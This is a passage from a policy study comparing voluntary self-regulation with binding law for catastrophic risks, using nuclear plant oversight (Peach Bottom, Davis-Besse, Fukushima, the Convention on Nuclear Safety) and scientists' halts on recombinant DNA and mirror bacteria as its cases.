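INPO's hardest case in its first decade was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what happened in a letter to the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the chief executive | |
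| December 1985 to January 1986 | Gives the plant the lowest rating, 5, and calls its standards "unacceptably low" | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management in a formal assessment and asks the chief executive to a meeting in Washington |
| November 1986 | Reports slight improvement and a rating of 4 | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Receives a tip that operators are asleep on duty and orders a shutdown |
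| September 1987 | Returns the plant to the lowest rating | Rejects the company's claim that the problems lie mainly at the plant |

The company's own investigation after the shutdown collected allegations that almost every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some time. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights. They also described one occasion when only one person was in the control room with the reactors running, and another when everyone there was asleep.

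INPO had used every form of pressure available to it. It inspected early, gave the plant the worst rating, wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. The insurer had required the company to have INPO share each evaluation report with the insurer. None of this changed how the company ran the plant, and its managers repeatedly disputed what INPO told them. INPO also missed the worst problems, and raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown.

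The key information came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) dates the tip to 24 March. A week later, the agency ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. It could do this before anyone was hurt because its legal ground, according to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), was that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would operate the plant safely.

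The NRC also imposed a fine of $1.25 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) describes as the largest in the agency's history. At three cents a kilowatt-hour, a large reactor produces $1.25 million worth of electricity in less than two days. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* reports that one unit stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December. Losing more than two years' output was a far heavier sanction than the fine, and the shutdown would end only when the company satisfied the NRC.

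But the NRC had also relied on persuasion for most of the previous year. Its officials had seen the plant's problems and, like INPO, had raised them with the chief executive, but it was the order that made the difference. INPO still mattered afterwards because it understood the problems better than the company did. In his letter, Pate argued that corporate management was at fault, that operators had become scapegoats, and that moving the same managers into new posts would solve little. By then, the company was looking outside for someone to lead its nuclear business.

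### Davis-Besse

The NRC succeeded at Peach Bottom where INPO had failed, but for years both failed to notice that acid was eating through the top of the Davis-Besse reactor.

The water that cools the Davis-Besse reactor contains boric acid. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and if one cracks, the leaking water can leave acid on the steel. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle saw it tip sideways. Next to it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through 6.63 inches of steel, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold in the pressurised water, had kept it from escaping. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its coolant.

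The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. Engineers had known about nozzle cracks since a French reactor developed one in 1991. In 1993, the industry argued that workers would notice leaking acid on routine inspections long before it did serious harm, and the NRC agreed without independently checking several of the assumptions. Tests had shown that the acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew about the tests. The task force blamed the agency, the plant's owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on problems that other plants had already had. INPO existed largely to spread such lessons, so the voluntary system failed as well as the regulator.

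Workers found the cavity because the NRC had asked for an inspection. After severe cracking at another plant in 2001, the agency recommended that the most vulnerable plants check their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant refuelled in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February. The threat of an order brought the inspection forward, but the NRC still let a reactor with a hole in its lid run for almost seven weeks past the date the agency had recommended. A second inspector does not provide an independent check if it accepts the same mistaken analysis as the first. Congress's audit office judged the affair perhaps the most serious safety problem at an American plant since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

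### Shared fate or a licence

One reading of this history is that soft law can control a catastrophic risk when there are few companies and an accident at one would ruin them all. The utilities paid for INPO, lent it their best people and accepted more thorough inspections than the law required. No statute made them do so, and no utility has left. Peach Bottom, where INPO's pressure failed, was one plant among dozens. Because INPO keeps its ratings private, outsiders hear about that failure but seldom about the plants that improved.

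The other reading is that INPO worked because the NRC could take away a utility's right to operate. The plants that quietly improved do not count against this, since their managers also knew about that power. The utilities' shared fate also depended heavily on governments. After Three Mile Island, utilities feared that politicians and regulators would close their plants or refuse to license new ones, as Germany later closed its reactors after Fukushima. If no authority could have done this, a well-run utility would have had much less to fear from an accident at another utility.

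The backstop reading seems to me the wrong place to stop, but it explains more.

INPO's pressure worked on companies that cared what their peers thought of them, but Philadelphia Electric did not care enough, and one such company may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The NRC was able to deal with Philadelphia Electric because it had the power to close a plant, but it could not have supplied INPO's detailed knowledge of how a good plant works. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's power did little good while its experts misjudged the danger.

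### A smaller backstop

The NRC is now reducing its own inspections. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required it to work more efficiently, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its rules and cut unnecessary burdens. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes to inspections. Together with others already made or proposed, these changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). King gives the previous level as 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, so about 1,250 would remain. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant operators will also take over the security drills that the NRC has led.

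The agency's main reason for the cuts is the industry's improved record, and Nieh has cited the strength of its safety culture. That reasoning is sound if the utilities would behave just as well with less supervision, but if they behave well partly because the NRC is watching, their good record doesn't show that it can safely watch less. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Crowell approved most of the cuts but insisted that INPO's work complements federal inspection and cannot replace it. Crowell also recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had faulted the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting those already running.

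The NRC's inspection cuts don't affect its power to shut a plant, and two resident inspectors will stay at each site. The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom were discovered through a tip, and more inspection hours might not have exposed them. Davis-Besse is the more worrying comparison because its damage was an engineering problem that developed slowly, and the NRC is reducing the size and frequency of some of the specialist team inspections that look for such problems.

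Other changes affect new reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule that limits the NRC's independent committee of safety experts to novel or especially important issues. In a letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), senior congressional Democrats Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked the NRC how it had assessed the combined effect on safety and what would lead it to restore a rule it had dropped.

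INPO is having trouble recruiting the companies that want to build these reactors. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy programme for new designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. This fits the view that voluntary membership follows binding rules, though many of these companies have only designs on paper and may join later. The argument that persuaded the utilities in 1979 is also weaker for a start-up, which has no fleet of profitable reactors to lose.

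### Industries urged to copy INPO

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, told Reuters such a body would need to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". Drillers can also suffer from a rival's disaster, because a government can suspend drilling for everyone. But they compete for the same oilfields, so they have more to lose than the utilities did by opening their operations to one another. Many drillers can also move their rigs to another country, which utilities cannot do with nuclear plants.

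Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025) proposes the same model for electricity companies whose power lines start fires. Like the founders of INPO, these companies seldom compete for customers and already know how to share staff and advice. However, they have less to fear from each other's accidents than nuclear operators do. A fire in California may bankrupt the company responsible, but it gives regulators in Florida no reason to shut down the grid there. Regulators also cannot easily threaten to close a company that supplies electricity to millions of homes, so they would need another backstop, such as replacing its managers or transferring its network to a new owner.

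## International nuclear safety after Chernobyl and Fukushima

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor in Pennsylvania, but no authority has that power worldwide. Radioactive fallout crosses borders, so a country can lose farmland to an accident at a plant its inspectors have never seen. Governments have responded with two layers of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, publishes detailed safety standards, most of which are not binding. A few treaties are binding on the states that join them, but their terms are much more general.

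### A standard that the Soviet Union did not apply

The IAEA sorts its standards into fundamentals (basic principles), requirements (what a plant must do to be safe) and guides (recommended ways of doing it). The standards become formally binding only in special cases, such as when the IAEA runs a project in a country or a government asks the agency to apply them (Günther Handl, OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 72*, 2003). States routinely follow many of the standards anyway, though not all states do.

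Katia Boustany, a law professor in Montreal, examined the IAEA's standards in *The Development of Nuclear Law-Making or the Art of Legal "Evasion"*, published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency in 1998. One IAEA code called for a system to confine radioactivity after an accident, unless the designers could show that they had limited releases in some other way. Western countries followed this rule. The Soviet Union did not require the operator of the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine to build a containment structure, and when a reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, its burning core lay open to the air. IAEA officials told Boustany in 1991 that the rule was already in the code when the reactor exploded.

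Boustany argues that the rule may by then have bound the Soviet Union. Under customary international law, a practice can become a legal duty if states generally follow it believing that they must. Boustany concedes, however, that the Soviet refusal to follow the practice could count against there being such a custom. No state took the Soviet Union to court, so no judge decided the point, and any ruling would have come after the fallout.

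### Two treaties in five months

The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only on 28 April 1986, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Lawyers disagreed about whether it had a duty to warn its neighbours. The IAEA's members settled that question on 26 September, five months after the explosion, by adopting the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and did so a month later. A companion treaty on emergency assistance took effect in February 1987.

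Two IAEA conventions adopted soon after Chernobyl are a good counterexample to the claim, often made by defenders of soft law, that treaties are too slow for dangerous technologies. But they demanded little. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report an accident that could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each state tells the agency what experts and equipment it could offer, but when a request comes, it decides whether to help and on what terms.

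Both treaties deal with what happens after an accident. Early warning is worth having because it gives neighbouring governments time to hand out iodine tablets and keep cows indoors. A government has to do almost nothing to comply until it has an accident, and in the meantime it benefits from other governments' promises to warn it. By contrast, a duty to put containment structures around reactors would have forced the Soviet Union to rebuild or close more than a dozen reactors of the Chernobyl type.

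### A binding treaty in general terms

Governments took much longer to agree on rules for preventing accidents. The IAEA's members called for a safety treaty in 1991, experts met seven times to draft it, and a conference adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) in June 1994. Before it could take effect, 22 states had to ratify it, including 17 with a working reactor. It took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl.

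The treaty's preamble calls it an incentive convention without defining the term. Lawyers generally take this to mean a treaty that relies on the parties' own interest in safety instead of on control and punishment. The treaty has high obligation, low precision and almost no delegation, the three properties that Abbott and colleagues distinguish. The 1985 ozone convention had much the same profile.

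Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, on existing plants, shows how general the convention's duties are. A government must urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements" to a plant that needs them. If it cannot bring the plant up to standard, the article recommends a shutdown but does not clearly require one. The government may consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects of closure when choosing the date. A government short of electricity could therefore keep an unsafe plant running for years without plainly breaking this rule.

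States check one another through peer review, normally every three years. For the meeting in April 2026, each government had to submit a report on its own compliance by 1 September 2025. Other governments had until mid-December to send written questions, and the answers were due in mid-March. The states then met in Vienna in seven groups, each mixing countries with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no plants. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), the groups discussed the reports over five days. With 79 countries making presentations, each got less than half a day on average.

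A review group can suggest an improvement or record a "challenge" for a country to address, and the country is expected to respond in its next report. The group cannot fine anyone, order a repair or formally declare that a state has broken the treaty. Unlike INPO's teams, the Convention's reviewers do not inspect plants and work mainly from governments' own reports.

### Evasion or gradual law-making

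Boustany complains that governments signed a treaty to avoid committing themselves, and argues that as a result "the Convention itself becomes soft law". The treaty is vaguer than the codes, although states usually replace a code with a treaty to take on a stronger duty. States must take "appropriate" steps and provide "adequate" money and "sufficient" qualified staff, but the text gives no criteria for judging whether they have. The negotiators had also rejected technical annexes that would have brought in the IAEA's rules.

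The complaint is about precision, and Boustany accepts that states still have some legal duties. General international law already forbids a state to let its territory be used in ways that seriously harm its neighbours. The safety codes can help a court decide whether a government took proper care, which gives them some indirect force, but again mostly in a lawsuit after the damage.

Handl offers a qualified defence of the treaty, arguing that its weaknesses are "more apparent than real". Its vague words refer the reader to the IAEA's standards, which experts keep up to date. At review meetings, governments ask one another how far they meet those standards. If they keep doing so, a government will find it increasingly awkward to explain why it ignores the standards, which may become binding in practice without a treaty amendment. The French lawyer Pierre Strohl made a similar point about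 flexibility with La Fontaine's fable of the oak and the reed, in which the reed survives the storm because it bends.

However, Handl does not conclude that peer review works better than sanctions would. The process has to be rigorous, and Handl found several reasons to doubt that it was. Governments that will soon face review themselves may go easy on others. Governments could also keep information confidential, and they excluded environmental groups and other non-governmental organisations. Substantive decisions needed consensus, so one state could block them. After the first two meetings, Handl wrote that the question of whether the whole arrangement was a success "defies an easy answer".

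Handl also cites a study by George Downs and colleagues, which found that treaties designed on this cooperative model led, on average, to less growth in cooperation than other treaties. This is evidence against the hope that weak treaties gradually become strong, though states may choose weak designs mainly for problems on which they already disagree. States added a precise protocol to the ozone convention within three years, but they have never added one to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The best chance to strengthen that convention came after the Fukushima accident, which happened in a country with plenty of binding law.

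### Fukushima and the regulator

In 1994 an Ontario court had to decide whether the legal cap on nuclear operators' liability for accidents made reactors less safe. Energy Probe, an environmental group, argued that it did, because an operator with less to lose would take less care. The judge accepted that this might be true in general but rejected the claim. According to Boustany, the judge relied on the fact that Canada's regulator kept its own staff at the plants, set examinations for operators and granted licences only once important safety issues had been resolved. This argument is close to Shavell's reasoning about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and it depends on the regulator using its powers.

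Japan had nuclear statutes, a licensing system and a regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and roughly 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability, but the company could not pay for the damage, and the state took control of it in 2012.

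Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012. The commission called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but did not order it to act.

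Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between them as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, so a strict safety order could embarrass the regulator's superiors. In a foreword, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. That explanation is hard to test. The United States also had one agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in the 1970s, which suggests that the problem is not peculiar to Japan.

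Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to keep the nuclear regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Japan had been a party from the start and had gone through four review meetings before the Fukushima accident. The duty was binding and reasonably clear, but no outsider had the power to enforce it. The other governments also relied on reports from the Japanese government, which had little reason to describe its own regulator as captured.

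Fukushima therefore counts against both binding law and soft law. Unlike the NRC at Peach Bottom, NISA did not use its powers. Legal powers are a backstop only if someone is willing to use them. Peer review would be most valuable where a national regulator is unwilling to act, but a review based on that regulator's own account is unlikely to reveal that unwillingness. Japan later acted on this lesson by abolishing NISA in 2012 and setting up a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

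### The Swiss amendment

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed a new paragraph for the Convention's article on the design of nuclear plants. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the paragraph would have required states to design and build plants with the aims of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". States would also have applied these aims to existing plants to identify and make appropriate safety improvements. Governments would have had to guard against an irreversible harm, the loss of land for decades, before the next accident.

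Two-thirds of the parties voting in April 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. A working group then met eight times under an Argentine diplomat, Rafael Grossi, and decided to seek consensus, which effectively gave opponents a veto. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States had derailed the amendment (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Russia also opposed it. On 9 February 2015, the conference instead adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety.

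By then, the European Union had made a similar objective binding on its members. *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) came into force that August, and governments had three years to write it into national law.

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Would have bound states that ratified it | None | Binds EU member states |
| New plants | Aim to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time | Same aim, and avoid early releases or ones large enough to need long-term protective measures | Avoid releases too early for emergency measures to work, or too large to contain in area or time |
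| Existing plants | Apply the same aims to find and make appropriate improvements | Assess plants regularly and make reasonably practicable or achievable improvements | Use the aim as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements |
| Outside check | Peer review | Peer review | Peer review, the European Commission and the EU's court |

The standards in the three texts are more alike than the dispute suggests. The Declaration is more detailed than the amendment on new plants. For old plants, where the costs are greatest, the Declaration and the directive both call only for what is reasonably practicable. The amendment might have been somewhat stricter on old plants, although the word "appropriate" also leaves governments a lot of discretion. The texts differ mainly in who can act if a government does nothing. The European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to carry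 out the directive, and the court can eventually impose financial penalties. A state that broke the Swiss amendment would have faced questions at a review meeting, much as it does if it ignores the Declaration.

Opponents argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments. This was a fair point in 2015, since the Declaration applied immediately. But the original Convention took 28 months to enter into force, and at that pace the amendment would have done so in mid-2017, around the directive's deadline. Governments could also have adopted the Declaration in the meantime, while they ratified the amendment.

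Grossi's objection was stronger. An amendment that only some states ratified would have created what Grossi called a "two tiered" regime, with stricter duties for some states than for others. A state outside the stricter tier might have felt less pressure from its peers. Yet the states that refused would have been easy to identify. Under the Declaration, everybody has endorsed the aim, and an outsider has to read the national reports to find out who has acted on it. Hans Wanner, then Switzerland's chief nuclear safety regulator, said that "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved," according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

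That verdict was too harsh on what governments had done without an amendment. By February 2015, nearly all the parties with nuclear plants had reassessed how well those plants would withstand extreme events, or had promised to. Within weeks of the accident, the EU's leaders had called for assessments of European plants. No new treaty forced governments to do this, but national regulators can order operators to make improvements, so binding national law supported much of this voluntary international effort.

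### Since 2015

The directive has made cooperation between European regulators more regular. At least every six years, they must choose a technical topic and examine one another's plants on it. They reviewed the ageing of plants in 2017 and 2018, and fire protection in 2023 and 2024. A binding rule therefore obliges governments to take part in peer review, which suggests that the two methods can work together. It is less clear whether the directive has made reactors safer, because few new European plants have received a construction licence since August 2014, and operators had already started many upgrades to old ones after the assessments of 2011.

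The Declaration has been part of the Convention's reviews since 2017. The pandemic forced governments to postpone the 2020 meeting and combine it with the next one in 2023, so six years passed between reviews. The parties reaffirmed the Declaration's principles at the 2023 meeting and again in April 2026. In its summary of the 2026 meeting, the IAEA gives the Declaration three sentences and writes that the national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles. The summary does not identify any plant that a government upgraded because of the Declaration, or any that still falls short.

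| Review meeting of April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Parties to the Convention | 98 |
| Parties that attended | 87 |
| Parties that submitted no national report | 13 |
| Parties that submitted one late | 11 |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,481 |
| Questions answered on time | 5,246 |

Some of these figures look worse than they are, because none of the thirteen governments that failed to report has a nuclear power plant, and of the 33 that asked no questions, only Mexico operates one. The other 65 parties averaged about 84 questions each, and governments answered 96 per cent of the questions on time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared the American report jointly with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The process has also become somewhat more open since Handl criticised it. The IAEA now publishes each national report 90 days after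 the meeting unless that government objects.

But this is evidence that governments take part in the reviews, not that the reviews make plants safer. China, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, submitted its report late and faced no penalty. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, has not joined the Convention. The most serious dispute in 2026 was about a plant that Ukraine is legally responsible for but cannot control.

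Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. In its national report for 2026, Russia claimed that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. Twenty-six of the EU's 27 members and several other countries condemned the claim in *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Britain argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and that letting a state report on a plant it neither lawfully owned nor regulated could undermine the whole process.

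Grossi, who by then headed the IAEA, asked governments to keep to technical matters and take political disputes elsewhere. The summary needed everyone's agreement, including Russia's. Its main text records that one unnamed party could only partly fulfil its safety obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote refers readers to another document for the disagreement about Zaporizhzhia.

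## Scientists' voluntary halts: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice held back from research before it had harmed anyone, whereas governments and nuclear operators wrote many of their safety rules after an accident. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and fifty years later many agreed not to build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Neither halt was required by law when it began. The 1974 pause lasted seven months and ended well, but the halt on mirror bacteria has no planned end, and the scientists who called for it fear that a single breach could do irreparable damage.

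### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He shelved the plan after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread among people. Some researchers worried more generally that adding genes to laboratory bacteria might create new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025).

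In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories could not punish anyone who ignored the request, but as far as anyone knows, all researchers complied.

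Scientists gave up little by keeping to the pause, because few laboratories could do the experiments, nobody had a product to sell, and their rivals had paused too. They could also expect the pause to end soon, since Berg's group had asked for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, gathered near Asilomar State Beach in California on 24 February 1975 (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). The lawyers warned the scientists that an injured laboratory worker or neighbour could sue.

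The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets. A more original precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting had left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme that went on to use genetic engineering to make them. It had nonetheless joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and took effect a month after the meeting. The treaty was binding but had no inspectors, and it restrained the Soviet programme no better than the scientists' appeal did.

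### Guidelines, an ordinance and some failed bills

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines that banned six kinds of experiment and set a level of containment for the rest. A scientist who broke the guidelines could lose an NIH grant, and other federal agencies soon attached the same condition to their grants. Companies that took no federal money could ignore them. Genentech, one of the first companies to work with recombinant DNA, had opened two months before the guidelines were issued.

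That summer Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked for a halt while a board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, studied the matter. After months of testimony the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February 1977. The ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind.

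The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Biogen moved to Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT probably explain most of that growth, but the ordinance at least made clear what the city would require of companies.

Members of Congress tried to close the gap nationally, introducing more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have put all such research, public and private, under a national commission. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills and presented new evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Kennedy withdrew his support that September, and none of the bills passed.

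NIH instead set up a procedure in 1980 for companies to voluntarily submit their projects for review, and many did. They would later need the drug regulator's approval for their products, and a court might well have treated the guidelines as the standard of proper care. Openly defying the guidelines could also have revived the bills.

Some researchers broke the guidelines when they had something to gain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing with Harvard to copy the rat gene for insulin, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with approved material. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to try to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. Others followed the rules even when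 this put them at a disadvantage. In 1978 the Harvard team flew to a maximum-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England to work on the human insulin gene, but Genentech, which had assembled the gene chemically, succeeded first.

Meanwhile NIH was loosening the guidelines. Its scientists had put DNA from a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and given the bacteria to mice inside a high-containment laboratory. The mice rarely became infected. NIH exempted several classes of experiment in 1978, allowed most work with the weakened strain at the lowest level of containment in 1980, and replaced the remaining outright bans with case-by-case review in 1982. That year its advisers rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary even for scientists with grants.

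### How much was luck

The control of recombinant DNA is probably the strongest argument for using soft law against a feared catastrophe. Scientists acted within a few years of noticing the danger, before anyone was hurt. NIH issued rules sixteen months after Asilomar and relaxed them as time passed without evidence of harm. A statute passed during the alarm of 1977 might have stayed in force after the alarm faded. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, suggests that people who use insulin should be grateful to both genetic engineering and Asilomar, since engineered microbes now make it.

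Binding rules might have been just as flexible, though. In 1978 Britain made it compulsory to notify the authorities of such experiments, and over the next few years its advisers also relaxed the containment they asked for.

The good outcome also depended on ordinary recombinant DNA work being far less dangerous than people feared, which nobody could have known in 1974. Suppose laboratories carried out 10,000 experiments and followed the guidelines in 99 per cent of them. The 100 breaches would not matter if the technique were harmless, but if each carried a 1 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 63 per cent. The absence of an epidemic is therefore good evidence that the technique was safe, but only weak evidence that the guidelines would have contained a dangerous one.

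The scientists still deserve credit for how they dealt with their ignorance. They waited as long as waiting helped them learn, then tested the danger on mice under high containment. If an engineered bacterium had been moderately harmful, the people working with it would probably have fallen ill first, and NIH could have tightened the rules. This approach would have been much less useful against a microbe that spread widely before anyone noticed it.

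Some assessments published for the fiftieth anniversary are less favorable. *Taking responsibility* accepts that Asilomar's model of self-regulation may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run, but argues that it has eventually led to distrust. In an early example, the residents of Cambridge accepted most of what the scientists proposed, but only after insisting on a say in it.

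### Why mirror bacteria are different

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. According to WHO, the UN's health agency, natural amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are almost exclusively left-handed, while natural sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

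In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met at a workshop to look for exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and settled on mirror bacteria as a compelling one, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. The foundation then awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for designing and building mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

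In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of the group had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk. Some members, including the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had hoped to create them, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

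They argue that immune systems might miss mirror bacteria or respond only weakly to them, because immune systems detect microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The bacteria could then multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Some common bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and their mirror versions could do the same. Adamala and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out an invasive mirror bacterium that lethally infects a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

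People might partly protect themselves from mirror bacteria with new antibiotics and resistant crops. But nobody could treat every forest, field and ocean, and the bacteria would keep evolving as they spread. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that neither responding to harm nor adapting to early signs of it would give much protection. Containment might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

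The Asilomar compromise would not work for mirror bacteria. It allowed risky work partly because scientists could weaken the bacteria they used. Scientists could also weaken a mirror bacterium, by making it depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. They add that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone else could fairly easily remove its weakness. Safeguards against accidents do little to prevent deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar organisers left out of the 1975 discussions.

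The group also sees little to gain from building mirror bacteria. Mirror-image molecules last longer in the body than natural ones and may make good medicines, but chemists can already produce them without a living cell. The scientists therefore want research on these molecules to continue, along with most research on synthetic cells. But they argue that nobody should build a mirror organism without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

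### What scientists and governments have done since

Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life after meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Their agreement was notable because the anniversary conference failed to produce a joint statement, as Bossu (2025) observes in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. Germany's biosafety committee independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*.

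Official bodies have mostly given advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and Britain's main research funder, UKRI, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for international guardrails to be in place well before anyone can create a mirror organism.

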